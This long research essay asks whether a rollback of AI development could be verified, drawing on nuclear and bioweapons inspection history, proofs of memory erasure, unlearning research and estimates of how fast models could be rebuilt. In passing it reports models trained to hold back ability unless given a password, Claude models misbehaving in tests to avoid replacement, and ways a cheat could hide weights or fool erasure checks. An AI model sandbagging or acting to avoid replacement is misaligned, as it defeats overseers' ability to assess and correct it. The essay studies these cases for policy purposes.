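In February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring, and in 2022 it removed the IAEA's cameras. The agency lost what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where each item is. Inspectors can reweigh uranium in a known store, but they cannot count the centrifuges that workshops made while the cameras were off, because those may be anywhere.

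In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites, and Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. The planners evidently believed that some of the programme existed only in people's heads. The IAEA estimated that just before the attack Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors did not get back to the bombed sites, and in November 2025 the agency reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of that stock and had not been able to check it for five months. The strikes destroyed equipment that inspectors had been monitoring, but left them knowing less about the material and with no way to measure how much expertise had died with the scientists.

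### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans germ weapons but has no inspections, and then expanded its programme. Much of the work ran through Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and the United States suspected a weapon but could not prove it.

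Proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and the organisation's deputy head, Ken Alibek, left for the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. British and American teams visited some of the civilian sites but never the main military laboratories, so nobody outside Russia has confirmed that all the work ended.

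Inspections might not have helped as much with germ weapons as they did in South Africa, because there was no material like uranium to count. Anyone with a small sample of a germ can grow more. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed system of checks, partly to protect commercial secrets. Model weights are similar to germs in that one copy can be used to make more, and AI companies also worry about protecting their secrets.

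### Is AI know-how written down?

AI know-how is much easier to copy than bomb-making. The British team included people who had helped design the American bomb, yet it still needed years to build one from its manual. A developer's training code, by contrast, gives exact instructions that another computer can carry out, and copied weights are already the finished product.

But some of the skill is not in the code. Researchers learn to recognise when a large training run is going wrong, and which results from small experiments will hold at a larger scale. In 2025 OpenAI tested how well people with doctorates in machine learning, or working towards them, could reproduce recent research from the papers alone. On three papers, the best attempts earned about 41% of the marks after 48 hours. That summer Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million each to leave their employers.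 It would have had little reason to do so if it could have learned everything from reading. Some of what it wanted was probably secret rather than tacit, though, and an unpublished recipe stays in a company's files when its staff leave.

Skilled outsiders have also reproduced an AI capability without being told how it was achieved. OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024 and did not explain how it had trained it. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model and had published its method, and within weeks other groups had reproduced the basic effect in small models. DeepSeek already had expert staff and its own chips and, like the bomb programmes after 1945, knew that what it was attempting was possible.

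The remaining craft would probably fade slowly under an agreement, because AI researchers can practise cheaply. Bomb designers depended on rare and expensive tests. When the United States suspended testing in 1958, some senior people left, and one designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the younger staff then put too much trust in their calculations. An AI researcher can train a small model in an afternoon, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow this without permission. Most commercial work on existing models would exercise the same skills. Only experience with very large training runs would be likely to disappear.

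AI systems may remove even that obstacle. The designer who gave up on his textbook could not put his judgement into words, but a model trained on researchers' code, experiment logs and corrections can pick up habits that nobody has described. Anthropic found that Claude was weak at choosing goals, the skill closest to what the bomb designers meant by judgement. If models acquire that skill too, a hidden copy would preserve the craft for as long as somebody kept the file, and waiting for a generation of experts to retire would achieve little.

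A rollback of AI would also face South Africa's problem with records. Deleting training code and logs would make rebuilding harder, but inspectors would need the same logs to work out which models a company had trained. Kelley's first lesson is to analyse the evidence before destroying it. That means letting inspectors see how the models were trained, which is also risky. After the invasion of Iraq, a US Army office put part of an Iraqi declaration on a public website, and the IAEA had to ask the United States to take it down because it contained information on how to design a bomb.

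## Can anyone prove that a model, or an ability inside it, has been deleted?

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It would fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail, and a 400-gigabit network link, the kind that connects machines in a large data centre, could copy it in 20 seconds. Inspectors in South Africa looked for hidden nuclear bombs by checking whether any uranium was missing, but copying a file uses up nothing that an inspector could count.

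A company that runs a frontier model for customers has many copies of it. Each group of chips that answers requests holds the weights in memory, and there are more copies in backups, on research machines and often in cloud companies' data centres. Developers also save the model's state at intervals during training in case of a crash, and a checkpoint from near the end is almost as good as the finished model. Before inspectors could witness a model's deletion, somebody would have to list every copy, and the company itself may not have a complete list.

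### Fingerprints and wiped disks

Inspectors can identify a file by its hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the whole file. Two different files practically never have the same hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the contents. A company could therefore give inspectors the hash of its weights at the start of an agreement without revealing the weights. When it later presented a drive for destruction, the inspectors could recalculate the hash and confirm that the drive held the declared file.

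The company could still cheat by declaring the wrong file, such as an early checkpoint labeled as its best model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses having chips record hashes of the weights they run, so that inspectors could check whether the declared file matches the model in use.

Hashes are little help in finding hidden copies. Slightly changing one of the model's trillion numbers gives a completely different hash, while the model works as before. A search for the known hash would find forgotten copies but miss any that someone had disguised.

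Confirming that a machine no longer holds a file is harder than it sounds, because the owner controls the software that reports the file as gone. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, solved this for small devices such as sensors. Their protocol has four rounds:

1. The verifier sends the device as many random bits as its memory can hold, and the device writes them over everything stored there.
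2. The device sends all the bits back, and the verifier compares them with the originals.
3. The verifier sends the program that the device should run from now on.
4. The device confirms that it has received the program correctly.

The erasure proof takes two rounds. Nobody can compress random bits, so a device that has room for *n* bits and returns all *n* correctly has no room left for anything else. The proof does not assume that any calculation is difficult, but the verifier must know how much memory the device has and that nobody has altered the hardware. The device must also get no outside help during the test.

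A cheating server in a data centre could keep its weights by storing the random bits on a neighbouring machine and fetching them when the verifier asked for them. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol that prevents this with a time limit. Once the device has filled its memory, the verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks, one after another, and accepts an answer only if it arrives too quickly to have come from a more distant machine.

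In two of their three protocols, the verifier also doesn't have to send a whole memory's worth of data. It sends a short seed, from which the device calculates the filling. Each value depends on earlier ones, so a device that threw some away to make room would have to redo a long series of calculations and would miss the deadline.

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes* (2026), tried this on AI hardware for the firm Amodo Design. The method produces many intermediate values that the device cannot keep. Filling 130 gibibytes would take 4.4 billion stored values but 9.1 trillion calculations, or about 61 hours on the processor tested. Dividing the memory into chunks and filling them in parallel is much faster, as long as the chunks are not too small. With a one-millisecond time limit, a cheat could do about 41,000 calculations before the deadline, so the test used chunks in which recovering a missing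 value took at least 65,536.

Wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take an estimated 43 minutes without its disks, based on scaling up tests on Nvidia H200 chips. With 15 terabytes of disk, it could take more than 24 hours, because the one-terabyte test drive slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed. Less than one gibibyte should remain unwiped, mainly for the operating system and drivers. A trillion-weight model needs about a thousand times that space, though a very small model might fit.

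The inspectors would also have to wipe everything in the same system at once, or the operator could move the weights from disk to disk ahead of them. Wiping a whole data centre this way would take it out of service, which its owner would probably resist.

Even a perfect wipe is evidence only about the machines inspectors tested. If an employee had already copied the weights onto a memory card, every server would pass the test and the model would still exist. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that hash everything entering or leaving a data centre by wire, so that an auditor could later demand to see any of it. This would make it much harder to smuggle weights out over the network, but only once the devices were installed.

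*Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) shows how to prove that data encoded in quantum states has been deleted. This does not help with model weights, because they are ordinary files that anyone with access can copy without leaving a trace.

### Who checked past deletions?

Switzerland tried to delete nuclear weapon designs in 2008. Its investigators had seized them four years earlier from Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, who belonged to the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The files came to more than 1,000 megabytes. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reports that they included designs for warheads small enough for the missiles of Iran and North Korea.

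On November 14, 2007, the Swiss government ordered the destruction of everything seized from the family, including all copies. It wanted the IAEA to supervise, according to Hirter, who chronicled Swiss politics. Officials took until the end of December to gather the files from different government offices, and the destruction followed in February 2008.

That December, a prosecutor came across 39 binders of copies in the archive of the federal prosecutor's office. According to the Swiss Parliament's *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010), an annual report on government oversight, the federal police had copied their report on the case and its attachments in 2006 and offered the prosecutors a set. Administrative staff accepted because it saved them the copying, and the prosecutor in charge did not know. The binders went into the archive for lack of space, and everyone forgot them. More copies had gone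 to two federal courts during appeals, and the officials had missed those too.

Nobody was hiding anything in this case. The government wanted every copy destroyed, and the forgotten binders were bulky and sat in the archive of an office it had ordered to destroy them. The IAEA could watch the destruction, but it depended on the Swiss for the list of what to destroy. A large AI company, even a completely honest one, has many more places to forget a copy.

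Copies probably existed abroad as well. A senior IAEA official told Albright that others were bound to have received the digital designs. Albright also expected that the United States had obtained at least part of the files before the Swiss destroyed them. Crail writes in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* that the network may have shared one of the designs with Iran or North Korea.

The government treated the rediscovered binders more carefully. An IAEA expert sorted them in March 2009, and officials replaced the sensitive passages with filler text before giving the papers to prosecutors. Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reports that the government destroyed the copies, including 58 pages on making nuclear weapons, after the judgments against the Tinners were final. IAEA representatives watched, and the agency took a few papers on uranium enrichment.

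The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete AI models. It first did so in 2019, in a case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, according to Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, which had trained facial recognition on photos from its storage app, gave the company 90 days to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with its users' facial data. Everalbum then had to confirm the deletion in a statement under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that another law or a court required it to preserve. The FTC could demand records and interview anyone who agreed to talk, but the order did not require anyone to examine the company's computers.

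Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, confirmed the deletion. Mintz (2024), a law firm, takes this as proof that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. The evidence is the company's own statement, though perjury is a serious risk for whoever signs it. In its compliance report, Paravision also says that its facial recognition is among the highest-ranked in the world and was trained without any of the forbidden photos. The company gave up its models and stayed near the top of its field, presumably because it still had its staff and could get other data.

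A recent case relied even more on trust. In April 2026, the facial recognition company Clarifai told the FTC that it had deleted 3 million photos that the dating site OkCupid gave it in 2014, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Clarifai told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on the photos and had not shared the data, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026). The FTC had settled with OkCupid and its owner and had not accused Clarifai of anything. Clarifai had held the photos for twelve years, so even a careful outsider would have struggled to trace every model built on them.

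The FTC may order these deletions less often in future. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said people saw them as "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the value of old models to researchers and users and the possibility that models have morally relevant interests. It also mentioned tests in which Claude models had misbehaved to avoid being replaced. Anthropic would have to abandon this promise to join a full rollback. No outside body checks that it keeps the weights, but checking would be easy. A company can show that it has a model's weights by running the model, but it has no comparable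 way to show that it has deleted them.

### Keeping the weights under lock

Since nobody can verify that every copy is gone, the parties to an agreement might prefer to lock the declared copies away. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme, the IAEA sealed the warhead design found there, and the design went to Washington for safekeeping. The United States suggested a similar arrangement for the Tinner files, in which a nuclear-weapon state would hold them and Swiss prosecutors would still have access. According to the Swiss Parliament's inquiry report, *Fall Tinner* (2009), the Swiss government never considered that offer.

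For a model, inspectors could hash the weights, lock the drives in a sealed container and check the seal periodically. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* suggests tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could watch, which would work in a vault as well as a data centre. Sealed storage preserves the evidence for later audits, and companies would probably accept it more readily than destruction. The owner could still break the seal, and although everyone would know, the model could be running again within hours.

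Splitting an encryption key would make it harder to restore a retired model. The owner encrypts the weights and divides the key between several parties, using a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. In the simplest version, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each party receives a different point on the line. Any two parties can combine their points to draw the line and find the key. One party alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through its point can cross the axis anywhere. A curve that takes three points to determine would require three parties, and so on. The United States and China could each hold a share of the key to every retired model, so that neither could decrypt a model without the other.

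The encrypted file could then be stored anywhere, since it would be useless without the key. Destroying the shares would in effect destroy that copy of the model. But the owner had the unencrypted weights before the ceremony, and inspectors would have to trust that it kept no copy. Like a seal, this method can restrain an owner that later changes its mind only if the owner handed over every copy at the start.

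A restriction built into the chips would also affect hidden copies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists a possible measure in which AI chips would run only models on an approved list. Part of the technology exists. NVIDIA describes a system in which a chip has to show that its hardware and software are unaltered before it receives the key to decrypt a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a licence that would disable some of a chip's functions unless the chip regularly received confirmation from outside.

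A smuggled model would then be useless on any chip that obeyed the rule. But most existing chips were not designed for this, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough against a determined state. An operator might also disguise a forbidden model as ordinary input data, so the restriction's effectiveness depends on how well inspectors can monitor what the chips are doing. Small models would largely escape the restriction because they can run on consumer hardware that no agreement is likely to cover.

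### Removing one ability

Deleting a whole model also destroys its useful abilities, so the parties might prefer to remove only a dangerous one, such as helping to make biological weapons. Researchers call this unlearning. Exact unlearning means training the model again from scratch without the data to be forgotten. For a frontier model, that would cost as much as the original training, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid the new training run.

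*Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) offers a low-compute form of exact unlearning for image classifiers that are calculated with exact formulas instead of adjusted gradually. The fully exact classifier scored about 49% on a standard ten-category test, where ordinary networks score well over 90%. The experiments did not include language models.

With ordinary models, developers have to use approximate methods, usually a short round of further training that pushes the model away from the unwanted material. The model then answers questions on the subject badly, but much of the knowledge may still be in the weights. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this in 2024 by making models unlearn a set of facts, retraining them on some of those facts, and asking about the others, which could not be guessed from the ones in the retraining. If the facts had been removed, retraining could not have brought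 the others back, but it recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning.

In 2025, Zora Che, Stephen Casper and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods meant to remove knowledge useful for biological weapons from a version of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3. Fine-tuning, or extra training, could undo all of the best methods within 16 steps, each a small adjustment to the model's weights. That takes minutes on a few chips.

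Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works much better. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the data and some on data filtered to remove texts on dangerous biology. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation and did not noticeably harm other abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, the equivalent of a couple of thousand books. They were more than ten times as resistant as models treated with existing methods after training. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool.

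In 2025, Anthropic also tested a filter for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reduced the model's advantage over random guessing by 33% on questions about such weapons. So a good deal of the knowledge remained, either because the filter missed some texts or because the model could work out answers from ordinary science.

Filtering training data comes too late for a model that already exists. In 2025, Bruce Lee and colleagues found that a new network trained to imitate an unlearned model picks up its visible behaviour without the suppressed knowledge. They also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights with random noise, then repairing it by imitation. Retraining the repaired model to recover the suppressed knowledge was as hard as retraining a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The method used 60–80% of the compute needed to train on filtered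 data, and people had to label only 0.01% of the training data. These results came from small models and simple tasks such as arithmetic.

Igor Shilov and colleagues changed the original training instead. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and steered what it learned about biology into a reserved part of the network, which they then erased. Restoring the biology knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a common unlearning method. A developer would have to plan for this before training, as with filtering.

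All this research concerns knowledge that people can recognise in a text. An agreement to roll back AI would probably focus more on the ability to do AI research, which draws on programming, mathematics and general reasoning. A filter probably could not remove that ability without ruining the model for most of its customers.

Every method also leaves the developer with two models, the original and the altered one. Inspectors could test the altered model for months and still not know whether the developer had deleted the original.

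### Why a failed test is weak evidence

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to check unlearning, describes a method that uses records instead of tests. The developer logs each training step, with the data and the weights at that point, and an auditor repeats the steps to see whether they give the same result. But Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that different data can produce the same weights. A developer that had trained on the forbidden data could therefore present a convincing log of a training run without it.

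The remaining option is to test the model itself. A model that designs a working piece of malware has that ability, but one that fails may lack the ability, may have been prompted badly, or may be holding back. *Forgetting by Rewriting* concludes that, with ordinary training methods, a model's outputs cannot show that data are gone. An edited model can pass every test of its answers while the information remains in its earlier layers.

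In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained language models to hold back by performing badly unless the prompt contained a password. These models would have appeared weak in ordinary tests. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the full ability, even without the password, but it was less reliable when testers had only poor demonstrations. Testers would have only poor demonstrations for a model better than any human at the task, which is the kind a rollback would target.

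Fine-tuning is nevertheless the best test available, and OpenAI used it on its own model in August 2025. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained the model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than o3, a private OpenAI model that the company rated below its threshold for high risk. This was a serious attempt by people who knew the model well, but it only showed what one team could do in one summer. An opponent with a larger budget or a better method might get further.

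Fine-tuning for longer cannot settle whether an ability has been deleted, because with enough data and compute, testers could teach almost any model the forbidden ability, whether or not it had ever had it. A more useful test compares the treated model with a similar one that never saw the material. If the treated model relearns the ability no faster than the other model learns it, the treatment removed about as much as anyone could ask for. Researchers could make this comparison in the 2025 experiments because the models were small. For a frontier model, training the comparison model would cost as much as exact unlearning.

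An inspector could therefore report how much effort it took to bring an ability back, and how much effort failed to do so. This helps estimate rebuilding time, but it doesn't set an upper limit on what the model can do.

### Models that are already public

None of these methods can retrieve a model whose weights are public. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA models to selected researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but the files remained easy to find. In April 2024, a Microsoft team published a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day because the team had forgotten to run a required safety test. Users who had already downloaded it put it back online.

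In both cases the owner acted quickly, and the models had been available for only days. Popular open-weight models have been online for years, and users have downloaded some of them millions of times. People also compress the models, merge them with others or train them further, and every altered version has a new hash. A government could order the large hosting sites to remove a model, but it would have no list of the people who already had a copy. If a developer removed a dangerous ability and published the corrected version, people who wanted that ability could keep using the old one.

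Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot remove anything from the published copies. Filtering the training data beforehand offers some protection, because it makes an ability harder to add later. For models already in circulation, an agreement could at most restrict the chips that run them. That might work for the largest ones, which need data-centre hardware and are only some months behind the best private models, but the smaller ones run on a laptop.

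## How fast could a dismantled AI capability be rebuilt?

A party that broke a rollback agreement would start from whatever had survived the deletion. With a hidden copy of the weights, it could skip training. A developer that had kept only its code, data and staff would have to train the model again, and a group with only published knowledge would first have to work out much of the training method.

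### A hidden copy of the weights survives

The software for running large models is free to download, so the owner of a hidden copy would mainly need chips with enough memory. A trillion-weight model that takes up one terabyte needs 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents to go unregistered, so a frontier model could just fit on a cluster that its owner did not have to declare.

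Loading the model would take minutes or hours. The memory left on the chips would then limit how many tasks it could work on at once, because each task needs space for its own text. Sixteen chips could probably run dozens of AI agents at once, whereas a large developer can run many thousands. Dozens might be enough for someone who wanted help with a single cyberattack, but not for a country that wanted to automate much of its research. Someone with a hidden copy could therefore regain the capability almost immediately, but could scale it up only as fast as they could find more chips.

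### The weights are gone, but the code, data and staff remain

If every copy is gone, the developer has to repeat the training. It already has a recipe that works, so it can skip most of the experiments that led to it, and compute becomes the main limit. A simple formula gives the length of the training run:

time = F / (N × r × u × g^t)

- F is the training compute that the model needed with the methods available when the developer deleted it.
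- N is the number of chips, and r is the number of operations each can perform per second.
- u is the share of that speed that the run puts to use.
- g is the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed each year, and t is the number of years between the deletion and the start of the new run.

Suppose a training run needs F = 5 × 10^25 FLOP, each chip has a peak speed of r = 10^15 FLOP per second, and utilization u is 0.4. Then 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second and, if the run starts immediately, finish in 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. With 16 chips, the run would take about 248 years. But if training methods become three times as efficient each year for five years, the compute needed falls by a factor of 3^5, or 243, and the same 16 chips could finish in about one year.

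These inputs are illustrative. Figures in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) put frontier training in 2025 at roughly 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, on hardware equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, so 5 × 10^25 FLOP is a reasonable value for that year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, which would give 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP for 2026. Growth has been uneven, though, and GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Some capable models also need much less compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025.

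With no improvement in methods, the formula gives these times:

| Compute needed | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp) | 19 years | 110 days | 11 days | 1 day |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP (2025 frontier) | 248 years | 4 years | 145 days | 14 days |
| 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP (2026, if the trend held) | 1,240 years | 20 years | 2 years | 72 days |

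If a company still has its data centres, deleting the weights delays rebuilding by weeks or months. The delay becomes long only if the company also loses the use of its chips.

Most of what the formula leaves out would slow the work down. Training takes several times as much memory as running a model, because the system has to store extra numbers for every weight, so a model that just fits on 16 chips could not be trained on them without slow workarounds. Runs also crash or go wrong, and post-training adds compute and time. But chips get cheaper. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the same money buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year, which would come to 3.7 times as much over five years.

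A developer could also prepare for a rebuild, as the German navy did with submarine parts before 1935. It could keep cleaned data and tested code ready without necessarily breaking a rule against training.

### How quickly do training methods improve?

The result for small clusters depends almost entirely on g, which researchers know only roughly. The usual figure of threefold a year comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied language models from 2012 to 2023. In 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed about fourfold a year, according to the essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

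Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability to compare models that had never taken the same test. It found gains of about 6, 10 or 20 times a year, depending on the method of calculation. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), Ho reviewed all the estimates and settled on about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50. He also called the evidence shoddy. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the method of the 2024 paper could overstate the growth rate by as much as ninefold.

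*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) separates two things that people call algorithmic progress. One is how fast better methods push the frontier forward. The other, catch-up, is how fast the compute needed for an ability falls once somebody has reached it. Catch-up can be quicker because followers know the goal is possible and can train on the leader's output. It is also the more relevant rate for rebuilding a deleted model, since somebody has already reached that model's abilities.

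MIRI found that catch-up, the fall in compute needed to reach a given test score, was 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, depending on how it averaged the results. It expects about 20-fold in the following year, with a range from 2 to 200. For each score, the method fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The yearly gain was 2-fold at one score level and about 30,000-fold at another. In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic called the method unreliable because of this spread but agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up.

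Other research suggests that anyone rebuilding under an agreement would progress much more slowly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold efficiency gain reported in the 2024 paper. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and measured how much compute each innovation saved. At small scale, all the known improvements together increased efficiency less than 100-fold.

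Much of the gap disappears if some methods save more compute the larger the model. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gain they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to two such changes. The bigger one was the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer. The other was Chinchilla scaling, a better way of dividing compute between a bigger model and more data. Their total gain for 2012 to 2023 is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1 times a year.

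Even that rate might not apply to a developer rebuilding a capability. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as developers used more compute, and that growth counts as progress when models are compared with an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can improve by 63% a year measured against an LSTM and not at all measured against an ordinary transformer. A developer that deletes a model in 2026 already has the transformer, so only newer methods would reduce its F. If an agreement also stopped training runs from growing, g might fall well below the historical rate. Scher guesses, with little confidence, that making frontier research a crime would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level.

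Ho points out, however, that Gundlach and colleagues used runs of at most 10^18 FLOP to draw conclusions about runs 100,000 times as large. They also ran no experiments on the choice of training data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the recent gains. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and the two designs do not look different enough to explain that. Developers have meanwhile moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, much of it written by other models.

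If Ho is right about the data, a rollback would have to cover data sets as well as weights. DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's ability and took about 3% of the compute to train. A developer that deleted a frontier model but kept a large store of its answers could train an imitation on them in the same way, and such a store is as easy to hide as the weights.

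The range of estimates makes a great difference to a small cluster. A cheat also does not have to start at once. It can wait for better methods, and the total time is shortest if it starts when the remaining run would take 1/ln(g) years, which is 11 months when g is 3. For a model that needs 5 × 10^25 FLOP and a cluster of 16 chips, the results are:

| Yearly gain in methods (g) | Length of a run started after five years | Shortest total time, including the wait |
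|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 248 years | 248 years |
| 2.1 | 6 years | 8.4 years |
| 3 | 1 year | 6 years |
| 10 | 22 hours | 3.2 years |
| 20 | 41 minutes | 2.5 years |

The 22-hour and 41-minute figures are unrealistic because they assume that an exceptional rate would last for five years and that a model could shrink without limit. But even the slower rates in the table reduce centuries to a decade or less.

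### What could a few chips discover?

An agreement that limited compute would make better methods harder to find. Barnett tested how much harder by cataloguing 36 innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, and estimating the compute needed to develop each from the paper that introduced it. A cap of 8 H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap equal to the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

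The transformer is one of the innovations that would have survived. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced it, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP for all its models and trained each on one machine with eight chips. A single H100, at the efficiency assumed above, could repeat that computation in about 28 hours. Another nine of the 36 innovations needed hardly any total compute because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Testing one of these could still take the equivalent of 50 H100s for a short time.

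Barnett's figures cover only published experiments, so they leave out earlier failed attempts, much of the later testing at larger scale, and private laboratories' unpublished work. The compute used to develop new innovations is also rising, and if the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. On the other hand, people working under a cap would have more reason to save compute than the researchers in Barnett's sample did.

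Counting innovations also ignores how much they differ in value. Gundlach and colleagues found that a modern transformer was about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM at an easy level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. They estimate that the original switch from LSTMs to transformers gave a 352-fold efficiency gain at the scale models had reached by 2023. A researcher with eight chips could have invented the transformer without learning how large its gains would be at scale. Many other ideas look good in small tests but fail in large ones, according to Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI.

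A covert group with 16 chips would therefore struggle to tell which of its ideas deserved a long run, and a wrong choice could set it back a year. This makes it harder to go beyond what existed before the agreement. It matters less to a group that only wants to rebuild an old capability, because the transformer, Chinchilla scaling and most of the other proven methods are public.

### Only published knowledge remains

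A group without the original code, data or staff would have to work out the details that papers leave out, including the tacit knowledge of how to keep a large training run on course. xAI, which had a lot of money, is a rough guide to how long that takes. It started in 2023 and released Grok 3, a model near the frontier, less than two years later. According to the critic of MIRI's calculation, Grok 3 is widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute. But xAI had hired experienced researchers from other laboratories, so a group that could not do this would probably need longer.

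Nobody would have to start from papers alone, because open-weight models would survive any rollback. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed-weight model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open-weight flagships had trailed by two to six months at release.

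Other measures give similar gaps. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models since January at four months on its general index of ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October) bases its estimate on a version of that index specialised for hacking skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute had earlier measured a gap of four to seven months in its own hacking tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

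Models that anyone can download trail the private frontier by roughly three to seven months, so a rollback limited to private models would undo only about that much progress. The loss could be somewhat larger, because the laboratories have stronger unreleased models that benchmarks cannot compare. To undo a year's progress, a rollback would have to cover models that people have already downloaded.

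Open-weight models that would remain available after a rollback are also capable enough to be dangerous. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, one such model, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Epoch AI also found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If that still holds, an ability that needs a data centre today could soon run on a machine that no treaty would require anyone to register.

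How much openly available models improved after an agreement would depend on who had signed it. If only the makers of private models stopped, open-weight developers could catch up and pass them. Lifland and colleagues expect slower progress at the frontier to slow the followers too, since they would have weaker models to learn from and less to steal. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out only 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, but followers then had a leader to copy.

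### What happens when AI does the research?

AI that can do AI research would shorten all three kinds of rebuilding, but it would help least a developer that still had its code, data, staff and 10,000 chips. Agents could fix code, prepare data and watch for faults, but they would shorten the 145 days of calculation only if they also found better methods or used the chips more efficiently.

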